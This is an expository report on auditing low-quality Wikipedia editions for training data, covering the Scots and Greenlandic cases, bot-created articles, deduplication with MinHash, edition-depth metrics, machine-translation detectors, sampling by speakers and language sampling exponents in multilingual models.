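The first proposals included deleting the whole edition or returning it to its state in 2012, according to Vice. The only other active administrator, known as MJL, answered questions on Reddit and told Verdict that editors were considering deleting everything the American had created. By 30 August, the most popular plan was to have a bot roll back the affected articles, but editors were still deciding which ones qualified.

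Rolling back an article restores the version from before a particular editor's changes. This can rescue an article that someone else started, but it also discards any good changes made since. If the editor created the article, there is no older version to restore, so rolling it back in effect means deleting it.

Michael Dempster, the director of the Scots Language Centre, wanted to repair the edition and thought the new interest could make it a valuable online focus for the language. He offered to bring the various groups together, contacted the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and helped set up a support group for people who wanted to rewrite the articles. Within two days of Dempsey's post, more than 100 people had offered to help, many of them Scots speakers. There were at least 20,000 articles to rewrite, so each volunteer would have had to do about 200.

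*Scots Wiki* (Thomas, 2020) describes what the volunteers did next. Thomas, who coordinates Scottish projects for Wikimedia UK, a charity that supports Wikipedia's editors, trained many of the newcomers. They held a two-day "editathon", or group editing event, at the end of August and another in late September about places. Dempster put an eight-hour introduction to Scots on YouTube. The edition gained new administrators who spoke Scots, and its editors reviewed articles, deleted spam, and wrote rules on which subjects deserve an article. They also discussed spelling and dialect, which matters because Scots has no single agreed spelling, so even speakers can disagree about what counts as a mistake.

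Thomas was impressed by the activity figures for the first editathon, but they included bulk edits made with semi-automatic software, so they do not show how many articles people rewrote. She opposed calls to bring in finished text from outside, arguing that a wiki needs people who stay and maintain it. She also regretted that some of the public attention became personal criticism of the young editor.

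Editors deleted most of his articles. Scots Wikipedia shrank from about 60,000 articles in August 2020 to about 40,000 in 2021. Wikipedia's article on the edition put the total at about 41,000 in August 2022. By late November 2026, the edition had 34,043 articles and three administrators.

These totals don't measure the quality of the remaining articles, since rewriting an article in good Scots leaves the count unchanged. But they do give dataset builders a reason to check the date of a dump, because one from early 2020 contains nearly everything the American wrote, while a recent one contains much less of it.

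### The Greenlandic edition and its closure

Scots was an unusual case. David Yarowsky, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Rivero that the more common problem is editors filling an edition with machine translation that no fluent speaker has corrected. The Greenlandic edition had both this problem and authors who did not know the language.

Greenlandic, an Inuit language with about 57,000 speakers, is the official language of Greenland. MIT Technology Review described its Wikipedia edition in September 2025, mainly through Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic. When he began managing the edition about four years earlier, it had roughly 1,500 articles. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written virtually all of them, and Wehr thought that perhaps only one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed. He started by deleting almost all the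 articles.

A growing number of the articles seemed to him to be machine translations that people had copied and pasted into Wikipedia. He found several kinds of error:

- Some had elementary mistakes in grammar, so that whole sentences made no sense.
- Some contained words that mean nothing in Greenlandic, or apparently random strings of letters where the software had failed to find a suitable word.
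- Some were wrong about the facts. According to one article, Canada had 41 inhabitants. Canada has about 41 million, so the word for "million" probably went missing somewhere between the original and the published page.

A reader who knows no Greenlandic could catch the last error, because it involves a number, but not the others. The people who pasted in the text did not know the language either. Wehr said that the text might have looked like Greenlandic to them, but they could not have known.

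On 12 September 2025 the Language Committee, which had earlier refused to close the Cebuano edition, agreed to close the Greenlandic one. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* includes a copy of the decision. The committee agreed mainly because the edition had never developed a workable community. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and there had been almost no growth in the last five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible.

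The committee also blamed machine-generated text, which came first from experimental Greenlandic translators and more recently from tools such as Google Translate. These tools often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. A single active administrator with academic expertise in Greenlandic, evidently Wehr, had to find and delete it. The committee added that people in Greenland seemed to view the project negatively. It decided to move the remaining articles to the Incubator so that somebody could use them later.

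Local editors had helped to save the Cebuano edition, but Greenlandic had no comparable group. Some languages with fewer speakers have more active editions, so the number of speakers cannot be the whole reason. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes a country where Danish remains the language of advancement. Public authorities there often write legal documents in Danish, and many Greenlanders study in Denmark, where universities work in Danish and English. The people best placed to write an encyclopedia in Greenlandic may therefore be used to writing this kind of text in another language.

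### Why translation software makes so many mistakes in Inuit languages

Translation software learns mostly from examples of the same text in two languages, along with ordinary text in each. A common English word will appear in its training data millions of times, while an equally common word in a language with little text online may appear only a few times or never.

The way Inuit languages build words makes this shortage worse. A speaker adds suffixes to a root, and one word can carry the meaning of an English sentence. A standard example comes from Inuktitut, a close relative of Greenlandic spoken in northern Canada. *Tusaatsiarunnanngittualuujunga* means "I can't hear very well", and its parts are as follows.

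| Part | Basic form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| tusaa | tusaa- | hear |
| tsia | -tsiaq- | well |
| runna | -junnaq- | be able to |
| nngit | -nngit- | not |
| tualuu | -tualuu- | very much |
| junga | -junga | I |

English needs five extremely common words for this. The Inuktitut word is rare, even though its parts are ordinary. If a root can take suffixes in four positions, with 20 to choose from in each, it can form 20 × 20 × 20 × 20, or 160,000, words. The entire Greenlandic edition had only tens of thousands of words, so it could not have contained that many forms of a single verb. Real suffixes do not combine so freely, but the number of possible words is still far too large for a small collection of text to cover.

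Translation software handles unfamiliar words by cutting them into smaller pieces. It usually chooses the pieces by how often sequences of letters occur in its training text, regardless of where one suffix ends and the next begins. The software can learn what the useful pieces do if there is enough text for them to occur often, but with little text it may cut words in unhelpful places.

The suffixes also change form when they combine. In the table, *-tsiaq-* loses its *q*, and the *j* of *-junnaq-* becomes *r*. The software therefore has to learn from a few examples that *junnaq* and *runna* are the same suffix.

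When a program puts a Greenlandic word together from these pieces, a small mistake can change the meaning or destroy it. If the program leaves out *nngit*, the word no longer contains "not". If it joins pieces that don't belong together, the result may not be a word at all, which would explain some of the meaningless strings that Wehr found. A reader can often guess what an English sentence with one wrong word should have meant, but has much less context when the whole sentence is a single word.

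Machine translation handles Finnish and Turkish quite well, even though they build long words from many suffixes as Greenlandic and Inuktitut do, because it has been trained on a great deal of Finnish and Turkish text. More good text in Greenlandic or Inuktitut should therefore improve translation, while mistranslated articles add more examples of wrongly built words to the training data.

### Estimates for Inuktitut and four African languages

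MIT Technology Review also looked at other small editions. It audited the Inuktitut edition and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages with more than several sentences contained some machine translation. For four African languages, it relied on volunteers who work on those editions, who estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Inuktitut estimate leaves out the shortest pages and counts a page even if only part of it is machine translation. If an edition had 1,000 pages and 200 of them were longer than several sentences, two-thirds of those 200 would be about 133 pages, or 13% of the total. Those pages would hold a much larger share of the words, since stubs contain so few. Models train on words, so the share of the text would be more useful to a dataset builder than either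 figure.

The African estimates cover whole articles, but they are volunteer editors' impressions, not a count from a random sample. These editors know the languages and have seen many of the articles, so they are better judges than most outsiders. But they may remember the bad articles best, because those are the ones they have to fix. It is reasonable to conclude that the problem is large in all five editions, but not to use 40% or 60% as a measurement. Automatic detection can give firmer numbers in some cases, though it also makes errors.

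### Wikipedia's translation tool and its checks

Some machine translation reaches Wikipedia through the site's own Content Translation tool. The Wikimedia Foundation introduced it in 2015 to help people who know two languages translate articles from one edition to another. The user picks an article and a target language, then works through the article a paragraph at a time, with the original shown beside an initially empty page.

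If a translation service covers the two languages, the tool can draft each paragraph. It uses outside services such as Google Translate or freely available models, rather than a translation model of its own. It also carries over links, footnotes and pictures, and points the links to the matching articles in the target-language edition where they exist. The user is supposed to correct the text before publishing it. The tool saves a careful bilingual editor a lot of tedious work.

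The developers knew that some users would skip the corrections, so the tool keeps the machine's version and compares it with what the user wants to publish. It warns the user about paragraphs with too few changes. By default, it blocks publication if more than 95% of the machine's text remains. An edition's community can ask for a stricter limit or, as on English Wikipedia, restrict who may use the tool.

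This check measures how much the user has changed, which is only a rough sign of whether the text is right. A translation can be excellent with hardly any changes or still terrible after many. At the default limit, a user can publish a 300-word article after changing a little more than 15 words. Someone who doesn't know the language can get past the limit by swapping or deleting a few words, which may make the text worse.

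The Scots sentence about villages illustrates how lenient the limit is. If a program had supplied the English wording as a first draft and the editor had then changed nine of the 30 words, 70% of the text would have remained, and the tool would have accepted it. A stricter limit of, say, 60% would have blocked this sentence, but also many good translations between closely related languages.

The remaining safeguard is other people who know the language. In a large edition, one of them is likely to come across a bad translation and can correct it, delete it or talk to the person who published it. The Greenlandic edition had one administrator to do all of this. If nobody in an edition knows the language, nobody can tell which warnings matter or sensibly decide how strict the limit should be. Bad articles can then stay up for years, as the Scots ones did, so an article's age does not show that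 anyone has approved it.

Users can also avoid the checks. If they translate an article on another website and paste the result into Wikipedia's ordinary editing page, Content Translation has no machine version to compare it with. Wehr described articles that appeared to have been added this way. A builder who searches page histories for edits made with the tool will therefore find some of the machine translation in an edition, but cannot assume that the other articles are free of it.

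## Measuring how much of an edition is affected

Page histories can show that an edition has a problem, but a dataset builder also needs to know how much of the text is affected. A sensible auditor would start with the counts Wikipedia already publishes, then run tests that need the full text, and consult speakers of the language last, because their time is the hardest to get.

### Authorship records and bot shares

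The share of articles created by bots is the quickest figure to obtain. Alshahrani, Alshahrani and Matthews (2023) calculated it for 320 editions in *DEPTH+*, using Wikimedia's public statistics of 31 March 2023. They counted an article as bot-created if the account that created it belonged to the official bot group or had "bot" in its name. The table gives some of the highest shares.

| Edition | Articles | Created by bots | Share |
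|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6,123,587 | 6,099,406 | 99.6% |
| Pali | 2,548 | 2,532 | 99.4% |
| Southern Min | 432,436 | 401,203 | 92.8% |
| Waray | 1,266,100 | 1,142,993 | 90.3% |
| Tatar | 499,963 | 431,558 | 86.3% |
| Chechen | 599,686 | 504,686 | 84.2% |

One source credits Lsjbot with 68% of the articles in Swedish Wikipedia. But it also puts the bot's Swedish output at about a million articles, which would be only 39% of the edition, so the 68% figure probably covers all bots.

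A high bot share is good evidence of template text, but a low share does little to rule out poor articles. The Egyptian Arabic edition has a bot share of zero, and people were also responsible for the bad Scots and much of the bad Greenlandic. The share is also based on the number of articles rather than the amount of text available for training. If an edition had 900 bot stubs of 40 words each and 100 handwritten articles of 600 words each, bots would have created 90% of its articles but only 37.5% of its text.

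### Depth and Depth+

Wikipedia also publishes a figure called Depth, which is meant to show how much people work together on an edition. The formula is

*Depth* = (edits / articles) × (non-articles / articles) × (1 − articles / total pages).

Non-articles are all other pages, such as discussion pages, user pages, templates and redirects. The idea is that an edition with many edits and discussion pages per article has an active community.

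Bots can inflate both of these numbers. Take an edition with 10,000 articles, 10,000 other pages and 100,000 edits. Its Depth is 10 × 1 × 0.5, or 5. If a bot then makes ten edits to every article, changing one link each time, the number of edits doubles and so does Depth. If the bot instead creates an empty discussion page for each article, Depth rises to 11 × 2 × 0.67, or almost 15. Neither change improves the text of the articles. In the Serbo-Croatian edition, bots made more than 41% of the edits to articles, and its Depth in 2023 was 746, far above that of the French, Spanish or Italian editions.

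Leaving bots out of the counts doesn't fix the formula. Without its bot articles, the Cebuano edition has only about 24,000 articles, but its redirects, templates and discussion pages are still counted. This sharply raises the ratio of non-articles to articles, and Alshahrani and colleagues found that Cebuano still scored implausibly high.

Depth can also mislead for very small editions. In 2023 the Greenlandic edition had 242 articles, 2,023 other pages and 74,746 edits, which gave it a Depth of 2,306, nearly twice that of the English edition. Deleting bad articles raises Depth, because the formula divides by the number of articles. Wikipedia therefore hides any Depth above 300 for editions with fewer than 100,000 articles.

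Depth+ is the replacement that Alshahrani and colleagues propose. They remove bot edits and bot-created articles from the counts and then calculate

*Depth+* = administrators × (active users / users) × (edits / total pages) × (non-articles / articles).

An active user is a registered user who has edited at least once in the last 30 days. Anyone calculating Depth+ should use this original formula, because Tatariya and colleagues invert its last fraction. On Depth+, English scores 377, while Vietnamese falls to 3.9 and Serbo-Croatian to 1.0. These scores are much closer to what one would expect.

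Greenlandic Wikipedia scored 0.70 on Depth+, which still put it in the top 50. Alshahrani and colleagues present this as a sign that small languages now get a fair chance. But the edition had three administrators and twelve active users, and the formula doesn't account for whether any of them knew Greenlandic. The researchers acknowledge that Depth+ does not detect machine translation, and that finding it requires examining each edition separately. Depth+ also falls to zero when an edition closes, because it then has no active users, even though its text has not changed.

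### Foreign scripts and identical pages

Statistics about editors are only indirect evidence of text quality, so the next step is to download a dump and test the text. Tatariya and colleagues, whose audit appeared in its final form in July 2026, took three filters that dataset builders normally use to clean web pages and ran them in turn over every edition except English. They took it as a sign of poor quality if a filter removed much of an edition.

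The first filter deletes every character that does not belong to one of the language's official scripts, apart from numbers, punctuation and symbols. It removed 3.33% of all characters but emptied only 7,782 articles, or 0.01%. Much of the deleted text was untranslated English inside longer articles, such as the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming. Most of the deleted characters came from editions in low-resource or extinct languages, such as Cree, Cherokee and Gothic, and were often placeholder text or badly formatted links. The filter also deletes foreign names in their original spelling, which a careful editor may have included on purpose.

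Checking the script of the text cannot find English in an edition that uses the Latin alphabet. Language identification may miss it too, because most identifiers that cover all of Wikipedia's languages were trained partly on Wikipedia. An identifier trained on the Scots edition would probably label that edition's bad articles as Scots. Tatariya and colleagues also tried an English-only detector, but it removed too much and mistook some creoles and pidgins for English, including Nigeria's Naija.

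The second filter removes duplicate articles. A program turns each text into a short code, called a hash, which is always the same for identical texts. It then keeps one article for each code, without having to compare every text with every other. The filter removed only 1% of articles and 0.16% of characters overall, but almost 60% of the 33,819 articles in the Yorùbá edition. Many of those consisted of a single word meaning "reference". In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages about different places had exactly the same text.

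Changing a single number is enough to get an article past this filter. Template articles usually differ in a name and a few figures, so the third filter detects nearly identical texts.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity. A program splits each text into pieces, such as words, and ignores repeats. It then divides the number of pieces that the two texts share by the number of different pieces in both together:

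*J*(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The similarity score is 1 for texts with exactly the same pieces and 0 for texts with none in common. Tatariya and colleagues removed articles that scored above 0.85 when compared with another article.

The Pangasinan stubs on Central Visayas and Central Luzon are a convenient example because each has only 31 words. Suppose we split them into single words, ignore capitals and punctuation, and treat each number as a word. Four words occur twice in each stub, so each has 27 different words. The stubs differ in the second half of the region's name, the population, the number of households and the area, so they share 23 words and each has four of its own. Together they have 23 + 4 + 4 = 31 different words, and their similarity is 23/31, or 0.74.

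Other ways of splitting the same two stubs give quite different results.

| Pieces | Shared | Different pieces in all | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 23 | 31 | 0.74 |
| Pairs of neighboring words | 22 | 38 | 0.58 |
| Single words, with all numbers removed | 21 | 23 | 0.91 |

Only the last method puts the stubs above 0.85. Tatariya and colleagues give both stubs as examples of what their third filter catches, so their software presumably cleaned or split the text in a similar way. A threshold of 0.85 therefore means little unless the builder also states what the pieces are. For short template articles, removing the numbers first makes sense.

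Calculating this for every pair of articles would take too long, since the Cebuano edition alone has about 19 trillion pairs. MinHash avoids most of the work by replacing each article with a short list of numbers. The program assigns every possible word a number that looks random but is always the same for that word. It then looks up the numbers for all the words in an article and keeps only the smallest.

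Two similar articles will often have the same smallest number. In the Pangasinan example, each of the 31 different words in the two stubs is equally likely to have the smallest number. The stubs keep the same number only if that word is one of the 23 they share, so the chance of a match is 23/31, which is exactly the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 128 different ways of numbering the words would produce about 95 matches on average for these stubs. The share of matches estimates the similarity, and with 128 repetitions it is usually within about 0.08 of the true value.

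Even comparing these short lists for trillions of pairs is slow, so builders add a step called locality-sensitive hashing. The program might cut each list of 128 numbers into 16 groups of eight. It compares two articles only if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For two articles with similarity *s*, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁶.

The program has over a 99% chance of comparing a pair with a similarity of 0.85, and about a one in a thousand chance of comparing a pair with a similarity of 0.3. It therefore finds nearly all the close copies and skips most of the unrelated pairs.

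### What the audit removed

This third filter removed far more than the other two, as the table shows.

| Filter | Articles removed | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign script | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Identical text | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-duplicates (MinHash) | 28.33% | 8.18% |
| All three | 29.36% | 11.68% |

The share of articles removed is much larger than the share of characters because the repeated articles are short. These totals depend heavily on a few big editions. MinHash removed 80% of the Cebuano articles, 58% of the Vietnamese, 47% of the Swedish and 35% of the Dutch. Cebuano accounts for nearly five million of the removed articles, probably more than a quarter of the total, so the 29% figure is not typical of individual editions.

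Deduplication also leaves a lot of bot text. It removes 80% of the Cebuano edition's articles, but about 1.2 million remain. People created only about 24,000 of the edition's articles, so even if all of those survived, bots would have created about 98% of the remainder. The filter removes copies of a template article, but a template with enough optional sentences can produce many articles that differ too much to count as copies.

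Tatariya and colleagues then sorted the editions into four tiers by the shares of articles and characters that remained. They used k-means, a standard method that groups items with similar values together, and set the boundaries after several runs and some manual inspection. Editions in Tier 1 lost the least and those in Tier 4 the most. Cebuano, Waray, Tatar, Chechen and Pangasinan are in Tier 4. Egyptian Arabic, Yorùbá, Swedish and Vietnamese are in Tier 3. The standard Arabic edition is in Tier 2 because MinHash removed 15% of it.

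The tiers agree fairly well with the bot shares. Across editions, the share of bot articles correlates at 0.63 with the share of text that MinHash removed and at −0.56 with the share that survived all three filters. This supports using deduplication when authorship records are missing or misleading, as in Egyptian Arabic. The share of text that survived correlates more weakly with Depth+, at 0.31. About half of all editions have a Depth+ below 0.3, so that measure barely separates them.

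An edition's size is a poor predictor of its tier. Tier 1 includes 113 editions in the languages with the fewest resources, which Tatariya and colleagues take as a sign that dedicated communities maintain them. That is surely true of some, but a small edition could also lose little to these filters because they don't detect the kinds of faults it has.

### Repeated phrases and varied vocabulary

Deduplication compares whole articles, so it can miss a stock paragraph repeated in otherwise different ones. Counting repeated word sequences can find such paragraphs. Alshahrani and colleagues (2024) counted sequences of up to 50 words in the Arabic editions. In the Egyptian edition, the count for the most common sequence fell only slowly as the length increased past ten words. Both methods miss machine translation that doesn't follow a template.

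Measures of vocabulary are harder to interpret. The simplest one divides the number of different words by the total number of words, but it is unreliable for comparing collections of different sizes, so a standard correction divides by the square root of the total instead. The Egyptian edition scores 88.1 on the corrected measure and the Moroccan edition 88.3. These similar scores don't establish that their vocabularies are equally rich, because the Egyptian edition has 64 times as much text and the correction evidently doesn't make the two comparable.

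Another weakness of the study's preferred measure is that it detects repetition only within a few dozen words. It counts how many words pass before repetition pushes the share of different words below 72%, then starts again, so a varied paragraph that recurs in a million articles could still score well. The Moroccan edition scored best of the three despite its many bot articles and stray formatting codes. It is safer to use this measure together with a count of repeated sequences.

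### A classifier for the Egyptian Arabic edition

These measures describe a whole edition, but a dataset builder who wants to remove bad articles has to classify each one. Alshahrani and colleagues trained software to do this for the Egyptian edition.

The researchers trained the software on the two groups of articles they had labeled by rule. The template-translated articles all had fewer than five edits and fewer than three editors, while the human-written ones all had more than five edits and more than three editors.

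They drew 10,000 articles at random from each group, trained the software on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The software could use each article's number of edits, editors, bytes, characters and words, as well as a numerical summary of the text that another language model produced.

The best version used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and classified every test article correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rules had already separated the groups by their number of editors. Every method tried therefore reached 100% accuracy using that number alone.

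The tests that left out the edit and editor counts are more informative. Accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 91.25% with the three measures of length alone and reached 99.3% with the text summaries alone. Template translations in this edition evidently look different from the older articles, though part of the difference may be in their subjects, since so many of the template articles are about astronomy.

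These results all come from clear cases, and nobody has measured how well the software does on the much larger number of articles that the rules left unlabeled. The researchers put the software online as the Egyptian Wikipedia Scanner, where anyone can look up an article. The online version uses edit counts, so it might well accept a template article that bots have since edited many times. Anyone copying the approach for another edition should keep the facts that define the labels out of the software's input and ask speakers of its language to check some of the unlabeled articles.

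### Detectors of machine translation and model-written text

Uncorrected machine translation passes most of the tests described so far. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested whether software could recognize it from the text alone in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. They first asked three chatbot models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) whether a person or a machine had translated a sentence.

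The models usually labeled translations as human. On one set of Swahili sentences, Claude Opus 4 recognized 77% of the human translations but only 27% of the machine ones. If an auditor gave it 1,000 such sentences, half of each kind, it would correctly flag 135 as machine translations and wrongly flag 115. The best result for Swahili came from Gemini, which recognized 46% of machine translations in more conversational text. Showing the models six labeled examples first did not reliably help. These models are more than a year old and newer ones may do better, but an auditor should test them on text of known origin before relying on them.

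Smaller models that the researchers trained for the task did very well on the kind of text they had trained on, but missed much more when the subject or the translation software changed. They were generally more reliable on longer passages, of up to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), than on single sentences. With the chatbot models, poor translations were easier to detect than good ones, which is somewhat encouraging for small editions, where translation is often poor. But even for Swahili and Afrikaans, training required thousands of sentences of known origin, and a language like Greenlandic has no comparable collection.

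Other detectors look for text that a language model composed. They are no help with Lsjbot's articles or the bad Scots, which did not come from language models, but they are useful for checking recent additions. In *WETBench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) tested them on text from tasks that Wikipedia editors might give a chatbot, such as writing a paragraph, summarizing an article or making a biased sentence neutral. Detectors trained on examples of these tasks were right 78% of the time on average. Those that needed no training examples were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

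The same group extended the test in *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026). Four ready-made detectors scored above 93% on whole English articles that a model had written from their titles, but only 47% to 73% on the editing jobs. Detectors trained only on whole generated articles relied on superficial signs such as the marks around section headings. The tests covered English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, and did not include translation.

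Detectors also disagree about text that a person and a model wrote together. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram and Binoculars both caught about 72% of fully generated text in one test, but that Pangram caught 94% of jointly written text while Binoculars caught 34%. Translating articles from a small language into English for an English detector is not a solution either. *CEAID* (2025) cites a study in which detectors wrongly flagged human-written texts translated from seven European languages more often than texts that people had written in English.

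### Why bad Scots and bad Greenlandic pass

The tiers look quite different beside what speakers and researchers have found in the same editions.

| Edition | Known problem | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | bot-written template articles | 4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | template translation | 3 |
| Yorùbá | empty pages, missing diacritics | 3 |
| Twi | missing diacritics, apparently non-native authors | 1 |
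| Scots | English with some Scots words | 1 |
| Greenlandic | unintelligible text, machine translation | 1 |

Three of these editions are in the best tier despite serious faults in their language. Tatariya and colleagues cite Twi in their discussion as a lower-tier edition, but their full list puts it in Tier 1.

The audit's result for Scots does not reflect most of the American teenager's articles. One of the audit's sample articles cites figures from July 2024, so the researchers used a dump made after Scots editors had deleted most of his work. His articles would very probably have passed anyway. The sentence about villages contains only Latin letters, has a human author, and repeats neither itself nor another article. Simple statistics would not have raised suspicion either. The median Scots article in the audit has 108 words, 66 of them different, compared with 106 and 67 in Luxembourgish,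 another Tier 1 edition.

The Greenlandic edition is stronger evidence because the audit put it in the top tier, yet the Language Committee found most of its articles short or unintelligible when it agreed to close the edition. A meaningless string of letters improves some scores because it adds a new word to the vocabulary and matches nothing else. None of these programs can check whether a Greenlandic word exists or whether a Scots sentence is correctly formed. For many small languages, no independent software can do this, since Wikipedia would be the main text to train it on.

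### Asking speakers to judge a sample

Only someone who reads the language can determine how much of an edition is affected. Tatariya and colleagues point out that this would be too expensive across Wikipedia's more than 340 editions, but it is practical for one. A fluent reader can get through a hundred 100-word passages, or 10,000 words, in a day.

The auditor should first remove duplicates, so that speakers don't spend time reviewing copies of the same template, then number the remaining articles and have a computer pick some at random. This sample can be used to estimate how many articles are bad. To estimate how much of the text is bad, the auditor had better pick random positions in the whole text and take the passage around each, which makes an article's chance of selection proportional to its length. Clicking through articles that look interesting or asking volunteers for their impressions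 doesn't provide either estimate.

At least two speakers should read each passage separately, without seeing who wrote it, and sort it into categories such as good text, understandable text with errors, text that makes no sense, and text in another language. A separate question should cover factual accuracy, since a fluent passage can be false. Mixing in newspaper passages and raw machine translation, without telling the speakers, helps check their ratings. If they reject the newspaper passages, they may be judging dialect or spelling rather than quality, which is a risk in a language like Scots that has no single standard.

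The number of passages determines how precise the result can be. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* passages is bad, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If 50 out of 100 passages are bad, the margin is 9.8 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 40% and 60%. Volunteers guessed the same range for the four African editions, but this one comes from a random draw that anyone can repeat. If 20 out of 100 are bad, the margin is 7.8 points. If none are, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true share could still be as high as 3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many passages.

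The size of an edition hardly affects the precision of an estimate from a random sample unless the edition is tiny. A sample of 100 articles gives about as precise an estimate for the six million in Cebuano as for an edition of 10,000. Greenlandic had 242 articles in 2023, so a sample of 100 would have had a margin of error of at most 7.5 percentage points, and a speaker could have read all 242. The margin of error accounts only for chance in which articles are sampled, not for carelessness or disagreement among the readers.

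An auditor can then combine the results of deduplication and speakers' reviews. Suppose an edition has 10,000 articles and deduplication removes 6,000. Speakers read a random 100 of the remaining 4,000 and reject 40. The margin of error is 9.6 percentage points, so between about 2,000 and 2,800 articles are probably distinct and acceptable to speakers.

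## Working out how much weight the text carries in a training set

How much an edition's bad articles affect a model depends on how the dataset builder uses Wikipedia, as well as on the share of articles that are bad. Some builders train on the articles directly and repeat those in small languages many times. Others never download a Wikipedia dump, but they select web pages with software trained on Wikipedia or test their models on questions that people wrote from its articles. Errors in an edition can therefore affect what a model learns or how accurately it is evaluated.

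### Articles as training text

mBERT is the simplest case, because Google trained it on nothing but Wikipedia. According to Hugging Face, which distributes the model, Google used the 104 languages with the largest editions. Choosing by size favored editions that bots had inflated. Of the ten editions with the highest bot shares in the 2023 count by Alshahrani and colleagues, seven are in languages on mBERT's list. The list also includes Scots and Volapük, but not Hausa or Amharic, which tens of millions of people speak.

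If a builder draws text in proportion to the size of each edition, the model sees very little of the small languages. If every language gets an equal share, the model goes through the smallest editions thousands of times and may simply memorize them. Most builders compromise with this formula:

*pᵢ* = *nᵢᵃ* / (*n*₁*ᵃ* + *n*₂*ᵃ* + *n*₃*ᵃ* + …)

Here *nᵢ* is the amount of text in language *i*, and *pᵢ* is the chance that the next piece of training text comes from that language. An exponent *a* of 1 keeps the original proportions, and 0 gives every language the same share.

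The Cebuano edition has about 120 times as many articles as the Tagalog one. The table shows how that ratio changes with the exponent, and how often a model would be trained on each Tagalog article compared with each Cebuano one.

| Exponent *a* | Cebuano text compared with Tagalog | Appearances of each Tagalog article for one of each Cebuano article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 times as much | 1 |
| 0.7 | 29 times as much | 4 |
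| 0.3 | 4 times as much | 29 |
| 0 | the same amount | 120 |

A low exponent therefore reduces the weight of an edition that bots have inflated. But it also makes the model train more often on each article in a small edition, including the bad ones. mBERT's training data had roughly 1,500 times as much English as Yorùbá. An exponent of 0.7 reduces that ratio to about 170, but each Yorùbá sentence then appears about nine times as often as each English one.

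Real systems count sentences, tokens or characters rather than articles, which can greatly change how much weight an edition carries. The Egyptian Arabic edition has about a third more articles than the Arabic one, but after software drops the shortest articles, it has less than a third as many words. Token counts can also distort comparisons between languages, because the software that splits words into tokens splits some languages more finely than others. Penedo and colleagues ran several such programs on Wikipedia text and found that the one for Meta's Llama 3 split the average English word into 1.4 tokens and the average Telugu word into about ten, so the same number of words would count for about seven times as much in Telugu.

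Google used an exponent of 0.7 for mBERT. In the documentation's example, this reduced the ratio of English to Icelandic in the training data from 1,000 to 1 to about 100 to 1 (the formula gives 126 to 1).

The exponent for XLM-R, a Facebook model that covers 100 languages, is less certain. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, report 0.3, after testing several values on a version trained on Wikipedia. Higher exponents helped English and French, lower ones helped Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 gave the best overall result. But *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) states that the original model used 0.7. The 2022 team retrained XLM-R and thanks one of its developers for advice, so it was probably in a position to know.

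The choice of exponent matters a great deal for a small language. XLM-R's training data contained about 188 times as much English as Swahili, measured in gigabytes. An exponent of 0.3 would reduce that ratio to about 5, while an exponent of 0.7 would reduce it only to about 39.

Some developers now change the language mixture during training. *mmBERT* (2025) describes a model trained first on 60 languages, then on 110 and finally on 1,833, with more even sampling at each step. The smallest languages appear only in the short final phase. A single average sampling exponent would describe this schedule poorly, so calculating an edition's weight requires the figures for each phase.

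### Deciding which web pages are in the language

XLM-R's developers used web pages instead of Wikipedia dumps. *Multilingual Data Stats* (2020) puts mBERT's Wikipedia text at about 80 gigabytes and XLM-R's web text at about 2.4 terabytes, or 30 times as much. Cebuano and Scots are not among XLM-R's languages. But builders need language identification software to collect web pages by language, and much of that software was trained on Wikipedia. Tatariya and colleagues note that this includes the identifier in CCNet, the system that XLM-R's developers followed to sort and filter their web pages.

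Most of these programs learn from labeled examples how strongly each short sequence of letters points to each language. They combine the evidence from a whole page and give the most likely language with a confidence score. If the Scots examples came from the edition as it stood in early 2020, the software would learn that English sentences with *wi*, *frae* and *veelage* are typical Scots. It could then accept English pages with a few dialect spellings as Scots, and give lower confidence scores to fluent Scots that uses *anent* and *ahint*. Cebuano examples taken from Lsjbot's articles would mostly be about islands, rivers and beetles, so they would not help much in recognizing a Cebuano forum post.

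Builders usually discard pages whose confidence score falls below some threshold. Penedo and colleagues trained Swahili models on pages selected at different thresholds. Discarding the 64% of pages with the lowest scores raised the average test result from 8.8% to 10.9%, so most of those pages were evidently not worth keeping. In a language where the identifier was trained on bad examples, the same step could discard the best writing.

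Many languages don't have this problem. Penedo and colleagues used an identifier called GlotLID, which recognizes about 1,880 languages and was also used to build GlotCC, another open collection of web text. *ConLID* (2025) breaks down a version of GlotLID's training data, in which the examples for 1,254 languages come only from the Bible. At least 900 of those languages cannot have a Wikipedia edition, since there are only about 340 editions. Identification of these 1,254 languages has a different weakness, because the training text is all scripture.

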